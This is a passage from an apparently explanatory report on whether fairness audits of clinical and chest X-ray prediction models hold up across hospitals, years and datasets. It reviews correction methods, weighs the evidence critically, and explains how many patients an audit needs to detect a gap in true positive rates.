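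| Mortality: accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Pneumonia: calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |
| Readmission: accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |

In 2013, all three models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Accuracy then fell for both sexes in the models left unchanged, and the gap widened. Few patients had any of these complications, so accuracy and the gap between the sexes depended mostly on how often the models raised false alarms.

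In 2013, the pneumonia model was more accurate for women than for men, but its true positive rate was 18 percentage points lower for women, with a wide confidence interval of 1 to 34 points. It therefore probably missed a larger share of pneumonia cases among women than among men. An auditor who reported only accuracy would have concluded that the model favored women.

The pneumonia model's race gap may have changed direction. In 2013 the model was about 1 point more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, and the researchers report that the gap grew, which could only have happened if the early advantage had first disappeared. If so, a 2013 audit finding that the model was slightly more accurate for Black patients would no longer have held by the end of the decade.

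The pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. A hospital that tracked only the size of this gap would have recorded an improvement. Recalibration helped men more than women, which kept the gap from closing. The remaining gap should probably not count against recalibration, because recalibration made the probabilities for men more accurate.

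Davis and colleagues connect this to the makeup of the patients. The monitoring system applied the same adjustment to everyone, so the men's outcomes largely determined it, just as their scores had determined the thresholds. Recalibration could also make a model worse by another measure. The readmission model's true positive rate rose without updates, but the updates pushed it below its 2013 level.

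These results come from tests for a trend over time, and with so many operations, even a small trend can be statistically significant. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, but they used a stricter significance level than usual. They could compare only Black and white patients by race, because other groups became too small when divided into quarters.

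### Gaps that stayed the same

Some audit findings still held in later years, even when a model's overall performance fell. The readmission model became less accurate over the decade, but its accuracy gap between Black and white patients remained stable because the decline was similar in both groups. Calibration gaps by race were also generally stable in all three models, except for an increase in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models.

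An audit's finding that a model works less well for one group can also hold at other hospitals. In 2019, the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind built it from the records of more than 700,000 US veterans, 94 percent of them men. University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on patients from 118 veterans' hospitals and on patients from their own hospital. It worked less well for women in both groups of patients. For the most severe stage of injury, AUROC was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*.

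Kidney injury isn't always harder to predict in women. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) presents a different intensive care model, tested at several centers, that had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes and no significant drop in any major racial group. The paper takes the result by sex as a sign that the model does not systematically overestimate women's risk, but AUROC can't show that because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

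Some reports of stable performance are too general to show that a fairness verdict carried over. Wong, Sapre and colleagues (*Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) trained a model on visits to eight emergency departments in one health system and tested it at a ninth. AUROC was 0.96 on held-out visits to the eight departments and 0.94 at the ninth. They report an AUROC above 0.90 in every age, sex and race group, and conclude that the model has no substantial bias toward any of them.

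But one group could have an AUROC of 0.91 and another 0.97, and both would pass. Equal AUROCs would also not show which patients the model flags. At a threshold of 10 percent, the model caught only 44 percent of agitation events, and most of the missed events could be in one group.

The outcome the model predicts may also be biased. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as agitated if staff ordered physical restraint for violent behavior or an injected sedative. If staff restrain Black patients more readily for the same behavior, a model that predicts those orders could score well in every group and at every hospital where staff act that way. The researchers note that such biases may influence how staff manage agitation. A stable audit result could then mean only that all nine hospitals have the same bias.

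Other studies test a model on a new population but audit its groups in only one of the two. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, moved a diabetes model from one US health survey to another with 1.29 million people. In the second survey, AUROC was 0.74 for people under 40 and 0.61 for people aged 60 or over. They did not report the same comparison for the first survey, so one can't tell whether the move created this gap. (They also report no significant difference between men and women, although the two confidence intervals don't overlap.)

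The age gap may have been there all along. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) found a similar pattern in a mortality model tested on held-out intensive care patients from Boston, where the AUROC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over. Older patients may be harder to rank in many settings because so many of them have the risk factors that a model relies on. If so, the direction of an age gap in AUROC might carry over more often than its size, but two unrelated models are not much evidence for that.

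### Closing a gap with more data

When an audit finds a gap, retraining the model on more patients from the group it serves badly can narrow the gap at one site but widen it at another. Cao and colleagues extended the kidney model from 160 decision trees to 170, using data from Michigan, where the balance of women and men was more even. The gap between the sexes shrank in Michigan but grew among veterans.

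The difference in performance remained after women in the two health systems were matched on their characteristics. The University of Michigan reports that the likely cause is something other than those characteristics, such as differences in how the veterans' system treats women and men. A change that helped in one cohort did harm in another, as with the correction that failed in Boston's cardiac units.

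Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this approach more systematically at 12 eICU hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients and then added 1,000 from another source. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of source. For the rows marked "recalibrated", they also adjusted the model's probabilities after training.

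| | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black patients, recalibrated | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| White patients | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White patients, recalibrated | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other patients | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other patients, recalibrated | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

So adding data could help or harm any group. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost every source reduced it for patients of other races. Tan and colleagues write that combining new data with recalibration gives better worst-case results on average. Their figures support this only for white patients, since recalibration made the worst case worse for Black patients and patients of other races.

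The researchers tested three rules a hospital could use to choose a source in advance: pick the one with the largest share of patients from the group in question, the one with the most patients from that group, or the one whose patients are most similar to the hospital's own. None reliably predicted the change in accuracy.

One quantity that did track accuracy was the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 10 percent of a group in which 25 percent have the outcome must be wrong about at least 15 percent of the group. A hospital could use this difference to choose data only if it had outcomes for its own patients in that group, and with those outcomes it could measure accuracy directly.

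The test samples were also small, with 400 patients each. At one hospital, less than 5 percent of patients were Black, so the sample would include about 18 Black patients, and a single changed prediction would move accuracy for them by more than 5 points. In a second experiment, on mortality in Boston, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and raised it by 1.6 points for white patients. Only 17 of the urgent admissions were Black patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one changed prediction.

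If no suitable outside data exist, developers can give existing patient records more weight, duplicate them, or generate artificial ones. Kumar and Rose (2026) tested all of these methods in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, using models that predict in-hospital death among people with heart failure. They trained the models on patients from Boston or on Stanford patients from 2016 to 2019, and tested them on 37,008 Stanford hospitalizations from 2021 to 2024. No method consistently improved AUROC within racial and ethnic groups, and some lowered it.

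The Boston data included only 45 hospitalizations of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, compared with 29,614 of white patients. Making the groups equal in size by copying records requires repeating each of the 45 about 658 times. About six of the 45 hospitalizations (13 percent) ended in death, compared with 4 percent of the group's 1,053 hospitalizations at Stanford in the later years. The copies add no information about the group, and they give heavy weight to about six deaths that may not resemble those at Stanford.

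Whether a method seemed to work also depended on the threshold. For some models trained at Stanford, adding artificial patients raised the true positive rate of certain groups by 4 to 13 percentage points at a 50 percent threshold. The gain disappeared at thresholds chosen to maximize accuracy on the training data. At those thresholds, copying patients or giving them more weight helped one type of Stanford model, by up to 15 percentage points for some groups.

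Without added data, the models trained on earlier Stanford patients flagged less than 5 percent of the patients who died in the later years. Only about 5 percent of the Stanford patients died, so a model that never flags anyone is right about 95 percent of the time, and choosing a threshold for accuracy pushes a model in that direction. Kumar and Rose also tested an equation from a national heart failure program that hospitals still use. Its accuracy was between 93 and 96 percent, but it flagged none of the patients who died in any group, so an audit that compared only true positive rates would have found no gap.

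## Do imaging models that are fair on one dataset stay fair on another?

Many audits of models built on hospital records had too few deaths in the smaller patient groups to tell a real change in the fairness gap from chance. Public collections of chest X-rays are larger, often with more than 100,000 images, and come from hospitals in several countries. Researchers can therefore train a model on one collection and repeat the audit on others with less random error.

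### 3,456 models from one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Each model predicted one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or "no finding". The researchers measured fairness by age, by race, by sex, and by race and sex together, which makes 16 combinations of task and grouping. For each combination, they used six training methods, with 12 settings per method and three random starting points per setting.

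They then tested the models on a pool of five other collections: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland (including the NIH data), one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi in Vietnam. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed, which is the false negative rate for the three diseases and, as before, the false positive rate for "no finding". They compared patients over 80 with patients aged 18 to 40, and Black women with white men.

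In all 16 combinations, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable:

| Correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when fairness was compared across age groups, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, compared across groups defined by both race and sex, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The second figure is rather uncertain, because its p-value of 0.0044 corresponds to about 30 data points, which would put the true correlation between about −0.7 and −0.2. The real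 uncertainty is larger still, because models trained and tested on the same patients are not independent of each other.

These correlations compare models with each other, so they don't show whether any one model's gap stayed the same. If every gap doubled outside Boston, the correlation would be 1, but an auditor who reused a Boston figure would report half the true gap. A correlation near zero could also mean that all the models had similar gaps, so a hospital's choice among them hardly mattered. The study is therefore better evidence about choosing a fair model than about reusing one model's audit result.

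Pooling the five collections also complicates the results. Only Boston and Stanford recorded race, so every result by race uses data from just those two hospitals. The mix of hospitals also differed greatly between age groups. Based on the published dataset sizes, the NIH supplied about 40 percent of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 but less than 2 percent of the images of patients over 80. The label "No finding" applied to 54 percent of NIH images and 10 percent of Stanford images. An age gap in the pooled data could therefore partly be a gap between hospitals, like the pooled race gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

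The decision threshold for flagging patients also changed between datasets, although the models scored patients in the same way. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. A hospital could do the same only if it already knew the outcomes of many of its own patients. If it kept the Boston threshold instead, its fairness gaps could be larger or smaller than those in the study.

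### The same threshold at several hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues did keep the threshold fixed. They set it for each model so that the model caught 80 percent of positive cases in a pooled validation set, then used it at every hospital. The number of models with a significant sex gap in false positive rate still varied widely:

| X-ray collection | Models with a significant sex gap |
|---|---|
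| Alicante | 46 of 54 |
| Boston | 93 of 117 |
| Stanford | 55 of 117 |
| Vietnam | 36 of 90 |
| NIH | 0 of 54 |

No model had a significant sex gap in false alarms on the NIH test set, but most did on the Alicante test set. The NIH test set had only 2,797 patients, compared with 13,438 in Alicante, so a gap was harder to detect in the NIH data. But 40 percent of models had a gap on the Vietnamese test set, which had only 3,000 images, so sample size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers had trained the models on images from all of these hospitals, so a model can have different gaps at two hospitals even when both contributed to its training data.

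The models showed no significant race gap in AUROC at either Boston or Stanford, but the tests could easily have missed a real gap. In the median Boston model, the observed gap was 0.060, and only a gap above about 0.08 would have been significant.

### Splitting a new gap into its parts

Yang and colleagues offer a simple way to see where a new gap comes from. Each group's error rate in the target cohort equals its rate in the source cohort plus however much it changed. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

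**target gap = source gap + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)**

They applied this to a model that they had trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, the gap in false positive rate between women and men was −0.1 percentage points, which was not significant. An auditor could reasonably have called the model fair by sex. In Boston, the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 points for men:

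**−0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.0 points**

The reported gap in Boston was 3.2 points, and rounding could explain the difference. The model had become worse at recognizing illness in both sexes, but mainly in women. Similarly, the skin-condition model in Colombia became less accurate for every adult age group, but most of all for the oldest.

The formula holds for any model and any two cohorts, so it can't explain why the women's rate rose more. Images of women might differ more between the two hospitals, or the new threshold might have affected women more. "No finding" was four times as common in Boston as at Stanford, and a threshold that maximizes F1 generally labels more patients healthy when more of them are. Yang and colleagues report that unequal changes in the two groups were a significant part of the gap in all the settings they examined. This is less informative than it sounds, because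 a gap can change only if the groups change by different amounts.

Still, under the formula, a model with no gap on one dataset will have no gap on another only if the move changes both groups' error rates by the same amount. A hospital can also use the formula to identify which group to investigate, but it can get the numbers only by auditing its own patients.

How much a model's fairness changes on new data may depend more on the hospitals than on the model. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that models of different designs lost performance in similar ways on new data, and attributes the loss mainly to which datasets were paired for training and testing. Models could also identify which dataset an image came from with near-perfect accuracy. If error rates for patient groups behave like overall performance, switching to another design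 would do little to keep a model fair. The losses were largest in F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Both depend on how common a disease is, so some of the drop may come from differences in prevalence between datasets.

### Corrections that worked in Boston

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error over all patients, so the largest groups count most. Yang and colleagues compared it with several methods that try to make the model fairer:

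- Reweighting shows the model examples from each group equally often, even if one group is much smaller.
- Worst-group training gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest error.
- Adversarial training adds a second network, which tries to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes from an image before making a prediction). Training rewards the first network for recognizing disease and penalizes it when the second network guesses correctly.

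They also tried a version of adversarial training that takes the patient's diagnosis into account, and a general method that averages a model's parameters over the course of training.

These corrections worked in Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points in false negative rate between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap with a similar AUROC, but they made calibration within groups worse. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 by age and −0.73 by sex. The impossibility results give reason to expect such a conflict.

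The researchers then asked which model a developer who has only Boston data should choose. They discarded every model whose AUROC was well below that of the best ordinary model, tried eight selection rules on the rest, and compared each rule's choice with the model that turned out to be fairest at the target. This time they kept the five outside collections separate, which gave 42 combinations of collection, task and grouping. Sixteen of these came from Stanford, including all that involved race.

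Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers measured that information by training a simple classifier to predict the group from the representation. Among the training methods, adversarial training gave the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

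One likely reason is that a very small gap can result from effects that happen to cancel out in Boston. Suppose a model is poor at recognizing enlarged hearts in young patients but also uses a feature of Boston's images that raises those patients' scores. The two effects cancel, and the audit finds no age gap. If that feature is missing at another hospital, the gap appears. A model that never used the feature would show a larger gap in Boston, but its gap would probably grow less elsewhere. Another reason is that the best result among hundreds of models is usually partly due to chance, and that part won't reliably recur in a new dataset.

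The evidence for this advice is weaker than its p-values make it seem. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two selection rules. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a value that small. It comes from resampling the data 1,000 times and treating each resample as a new observation, so more resampling would shrink the p-value without adding any patients. If each rule had 1,000 resamples, the p-value corresponds to the low-information rule winning in about 76 percent of random pairs of resamples. By the same calculation, adversarial training beat ordinary training in about 80 percent of pairs. These results favor the advice but are far from conclusive.

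Other corrections have the same goal but don't use adversarial training. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained models on rotated, stretched, shrunk and bent X-rays, which made it harder for the models to recognize a patient's race or age. In Boston, the average disparity in error rate fell from 5.5 to 5.2 points by race and from 20.8 to 17.9 points by age. The confidence intervals were much wider than these changes, and no method they compared was best on every measure and for every group. This approach can be used without knowing the patients' demographics.

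Balancing training data by race may not be enough to remove racial gaps in error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category and others on the natural mix. In models built on these networks, the median race gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 percentage points with balanced data and 8.9 with the natural mix. The gap was 9.3 points when the network had random, untrained parameters. They balanced the data only in the first stage of training, so balancing it in the final stage might still help.

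Researchers still develop fairness corrections on a single image collection. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new method with six alternatives on Stanford images. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) uses only the NIH collection because computing resources were limited. The fairest model in Boston was often not the fairest elsewhere, so a result from one collection is weak evidence that a correction will help at another hospital.

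### Removing demographic information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that removing demographic information can create new bias. A model may encode a patient's sex because the medical signs it uses are more common in one sex. Removing all information about sex can then remove some of the medical information.

Their mathematical argument begins with a representation that has the same distribution in men and women. A model that uses only that representation must flag the same share of men and women, so it satisfies demographic parity. Suppose 20 percent of men and 5 percent of women have pneumonia, as at hospital B in the earlier example. If the model flags 20 percent of each group, it could be right about every man, but it must be wrong about at least 15 percent of women. If it flags 5 percent, it must be wrong about at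 least 15 percent of men. In general, the two groups' error rates must add to at least the difference between their base rates.

A weaker requirement is that the representation has the same distribution in men and women who have the same outcome, so that sick men match sick women and healthy men match healthy women. The overall distributions for men and women may still differ. Meeting this requirement guarantees equalized odds. Unlike the stronger requirement, both this requirement and equalized odds still hold when only the base rates change.

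Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on Stanford X-rays, after removing half of the women with the disease to widen the difference in base rates. Each cell shows the result for fluid in the lungs (edema), then for an enlarged heart.

| | Ordinary model | Sex removed overall | Sex removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for disease | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| AUROC for guessing sex from the representation | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
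| Equalized odds gap | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
| Gap in average calibration error | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

On X-rays, removing information about sex made the error rates more equal, which is the kind of fairness Yang and colleagues measured, but it introduced new bias in predictive value and calibration. A doctor who read the corrected model's probabilities would be more misled about one sex than before.

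Removing group information overall had more alarming results on tables of data about income, crime and credit. The equalized odds gap grew in four of five such datasets, rising from 0.05 to 0.31 in Dutch census data. Removing the information within each outcome instead reduced the gap in four of the five.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they report different experiments. Yang and colleagues took models that contained more or less demographic information and compared their error rates at other hospitals. This tests whether fairness carries over, but the models also differed in other ways, so having less demographic information may not be what made some of them fairer. Parikh and colleagues deliberately removed demographic information and measured the effect, but they tested their X-ray models only at Stanford. Using tabular data, they also tested models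 on populations with new base rates, but kept the way each outcome appears in the data fixed. In that test, the equalized odds gap stayed small when they had removed demographic information within each outcome, as the theory predicts. At a new hospital, the way outcomes appear in the data would probably change too.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a benefit because their methods removed only some of the demographic information. Even Parikh and colleagues' own best X-ray models retained enough for a classifier to guess a patient's sex better than chance. They also agree that ordinary models often contain more of this information than they need. Both papers are therefore compatible with reducing it somewhat, but neither supports removing all of it when base rates differ.

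In theory, it is better to remove demographic information within each outcome, but in the Boston experiment the version that ignored outcomes gave the smallest average gap at other hospitals. That may be because incomplete removal does less harm, or because the difference between the methods was small. A model still needs an audit even if its representation contains little demographic information. Parikh and colleagues point out that the measured level depends on the dataset, so a representation that reveals little about race in Boston might reveal more at Stanford.

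### Training on synthetic images

Developers can add synthetic images of patients who are rare in the training data instead of removing information. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on real medical images and used it to produce synthetic ones, in some experiments with equal numbers for each group. They then trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

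For chest X-rays, both the generator and the diagnostic model were trained on 201,055 Stanford images, and the diagnostic model was then tested on 17,723 NIH images. Compared with the baseline, average AUROC over five conditions rose by 5.2 percent and the sex gap in AUROC shrank by 44.6 percent. The NIH data don't include race, so the race gap in AUROC could be checked only at Stanford, where it shrank by 31.7 percent. These are relative changes, so shrinking an AUROC gap of 0.02 by 44.6 percent would remove less than 0.01.

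In dermatology, the improvement was larger. The researchers created a training set with at most 100 images from the less represented sex, then tested models on Australian patients, many of whom had high-risk conditions such as melanoma. Synthetic images raised the true positive rate for high-risk conditions by 63.5 percent relative to the baseline and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. But the generator was trained on unlabeled images from the Australian source, whereas the generator in the X-ray experiment was trained on no NIH images. A hospital that shared some unlabeled images with the developer might see a similar benefit, but one that shared none might not.

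Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues generated about 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays, spread much more evenly by race than the real data (*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, 2025). They trained a model first on these images and then on about 66,000 real ones from Boston. The table compares it with a model whose only chest X-ray training was on the real images. Each gap is between the best-served and worst-served groups, and the arrow shows the change due to the synthetic images.

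| | AUROC gap by sex and race | AUROC gap by sex and age | Gap in missed illness by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.110 → 0.104 | 61 → 52 points |
| Stanford | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 43 → 35 points |
| NIH | Race not recorded | 0.210 → 0.168 | 35 → 27 points |
| Alicante | Race not recorded | 0.295 → 0.315 | 60 → 49 points |

The first number in each cell is for the same model, and it varies a lot between hospitals. The AUROC gap by sex and race was three times as large in Boston as at Stanford, and the gap by sex and age was nearly three times as large in Alicante as in Boston. Part of the Boston race gap is probably noise. The test set had 7,584 images, and if it resembled the training set, fewer than 300 were of Asian patients, whom the researchers then divided by sex. The difference between the best and worst of eight groups tends to be large when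 some groups are small.

The effect of the correction on AUROC gaps also varied. Synthetic images made no apparent difference to the race gap in Boston, but they appeared to reduce it by a quarter at Stanford. In Alicante, the age gap grew slightly. The confidence intervals before and after the correction overlap at both Stanford and Alicante, so either change could be due to chance.

The gap in missed illness shrank more consistently, by 15 to 23 percent in all four collections. This is good evidence that the benefit of a correction can carry over. The correction changes how the model learns to read images, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for local patients, as group-specific thresholds do. Even after the correction, the gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups were 27 to 52 points, so a hospital could reasonably expect the method to reduce unfairness but not eliminate it.

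Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor or biased generator could make the problem worse, for example by producing wrong images of a rare condition in one group. They recommend using synthetic images only as a supplement to collecting more real data, and testing on real patients from outside the main source.

### Harms that recur

Some findings of bias have carried over better. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines CheXzero, a model trained on Boston X-rays and the radiologists' reports, without disease labels. In Boston, it missed illness more often in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and more often still in people who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Black women. Similar disparities appeared at Stanford, the NIH and the Vietnamese hospitals.

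In Alicante, the researchers examined 48 findings for which CheXzero had an AUROC of at least 0.7. The sex gap in missed cases was larger than 5 points for 31 of them, and the age gap was larger than 20 points for 45. A few of these gaps are extreme because few images showed the finding. For tracheostomy tubes, the age gap was 100 points, but only 163 images showed one, and few of those patients can have been under 40. Only Boston and Stanford recorded race, so the result for Black patients comes from two of the five hospitals.

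On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero recognized several conditions about as well as three radiologists, but it also had larger gaps between groups in missed cases than they did for all three conditions shown in the main comparison. The radiologists read the same images, which makes it less likely that X-rays of some groups are harder to interpret. The comparison is less convincing for race because, if the test set resembled the full Stanford collection, only about 36 of the images were of Black patients, and fewer still showed any given condition. The very small p-values again come from resampling.

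The size of the gaps still depended on the hospital, and so did the ranking of models. The researchers compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on labeled images that had almost the same AUROC in Boston. CheXzero had smaller gaps there for every task and group they compared, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other collections. A hospital elsewhere that relied on the Boston audit to choose between them would probably have picked the less fair model.

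The decomposition helps explain why evidence of harm may carry over when evidence of fairness doesn't. Suppose that moving to a new hospital changes two groups' rates of missed illness by amounts that differ by up to 5 points in either direction. A gap of zero would stay at zero only if both rates changed by the same amount, and it could become a 5-point gap against either group. A 20-point gap would end up between 15 and 25 points, so the same group would still be worse off. The changes would have to differ by at least 20 points to cancel that gap.

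Imaging models that are fair on one dataset sometimes stay fair on another. In the 2021 study that started the underdiagnosis dispute, the sex and age groups that fared worst in Boston and at Stanford were not the ones that fared worst at the NIH, whose patients were unusual. A hospital that learns of a large gap elsewhere has good reason to look for the same gap among its own patients, but it can't assume the gap will be the same size and should check which group fares worse. A report of no gap elsewhere is a much weaker reason to skip the check than a report of a large gap is to do it.

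## When is a difference between two audits more than noise?

Two audits of the same model can report different gaps even when the patient population has not changed, because each audit covers only a sample of patients. If few patients in a group have the outcome, two or three extra missed cases can create, close or reverse a gap.

### Counting patients with the outcome

A true positive rate is based only on patients who have the outcome, so its precision depends on how many of them the audit includes. In a group of 2,000 patients with a base rate of 5 percent, the rate is based on 100 people.

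Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of patients an audit needs. Rearranging it gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that an audit of a given size would find with a stated probability, usually 80 percent:

**minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂)/n₂)**

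Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The square root is the standard error, which is how much the measured gap typically varies by chance. An observed gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

Suppose the true positive rate is about 70 percent and each group has 100 patients with the outcome. The standard error is √(0.21/100 + 0.21/100), or 6.5 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 18 points. If the true gap were 10 points, the audit would miss it about two times out of three.

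The size of the smaller group limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. With 100 such patients in one group and an unlimited number in the other, the minimum detectable difference is still 13 points. It rises to 22 points if the smaller group has 33 such patients, which is the number of Black patients who died in the Stanford cohort of Röösli and colleagues.

False positive rates are usually easier to compare than true positive rates, because they are calculated from patients without the outcome, who are usually the majority. With 1,000 patients in each group and a base rate of 10 percent, an audit could detect a gap of about 4 points between false positive rates near 10 percent, but only a gap of about 18 points between true positive rates near 70 percent. If such an audit finds that equalized odds holds, this is therefore much better evidence that the groups have similar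 false positive rates than that they have similar true positive rates.

A larger group can give a less precise result. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on 22,281 of the Stanford X-rays. The true positive rate was 47 percent, give or take 8 points, for 711 X-rays of very obese patients, and 44 percent, give or take 11 points, for 908 X-rays of patients with a lung lesion. The interval widths imply that about 150 X-rays in the first group showed an enlarged heart, but only about 80 in the second.

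Large datasets can still have small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a kidney injury dataset of 20,413 patients, of whom 508 are Asian. If a fifth of them had kidney injury, an audit of that group would include only about 100 people with the condition. Many audits have less data. The median subgroup in the benchmark of Roy and colleagues has 308 patients in total, including those without the outcome. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tests models that read heart ultrasounds. Its confidence intervals for balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) were 21 points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other racial and ethnic groups, and a 100-point interval includes every possible value.

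Auditors who can choose which records to collect can get more precision from the same number of patients. Singh and colleagues show that it is best to sample each group in proportion to how variable the measure is in that group. If 5 percent of women and 20 percent of men have the outcome and the true positive rate is about 70 percent in both, the auditor should sample two women for every man. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 7,400 patients, instead of 8,200 with groups of equal size.

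### Comparing a gap between two cohorts

To test whether a gap changed between a source and a target cohort, an auditor must compare four true positive rates, each with its own sampling error. This adds two terms under the square root in the formula, so with four groups of equal size the minimum detectable difference grows by a factor of √2. The table again assumes true positive rates near 70 percent.

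| Patients with the outcome, per group in each cohort | Smallest detectable gap in one cohort | Smallest detectable change between cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 32 points | 45 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 26 points |
| 330 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 660 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 2,640 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

Detecting a 10-point change takes about 660 patients with the outcome per group in each cohort. If 10 percent of patients have the outcome, that means 6,600 patients per group in each cohort, or 26,400 in total for two groups and two cohorts.

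A large sample at the target hospital can't make up for a small source audit. If the source audit had 100 patients with the outcome in each group, the hospital could not reliably detect a change smaller than 18 points, even with unlimited data of its own.

Comparing verdicts instead of doing this calculation can mislead, because a verdict depends on the size of the audit as well as the size of the gap. Suppose hospital A has 400 patients with the outcome in each group, and the model catches 75 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women. That 10-point gap is clearly significant (p = 0.002). Hospital B has 100 such patients in each group, and the model catches 74 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women. That 8-point gap is not significant (p = 0.2), so the verdicts alone would suggest that the unfairness had disappeared at hospital B. But the gaps differ by only 2 points, and the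 95 percent interval for that difference runs from a decrease of 16 points to an increase of 12. The main difference between the two audits is their size. The opioid model that seemed fair on a small test set at Stanford and unfair among 397,150 veterans may be a real example.

Conversely, two audits can differ by more than noise even when neither finds a significant gap. Suppose two hospitals each audit a model on 100 men and 100 women who had the outcome. At hospital A the model catches 76 percent of the men and 64 percent of the women, and at hospital B it catches 64 percent of the men and 76 percent of the women. Neither 12-point gap is quite significant. But because the gaps run in opposite directions, they differ by 24 points, give or take 18, which is good evidence that the model behaves differently at the two hospitals.

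### The largest of many gaps

Many audits compare more than two groups and report the difference between the best and the worst. This number is positive even when the model works equally well for everyone, because some group will always come out on top by luck. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 patients with the outcome and the model catches 70 percent of them in every group, however the auditor divides them:

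| Number of groups | Patients with the outcome in each | Average largest gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 14 points |
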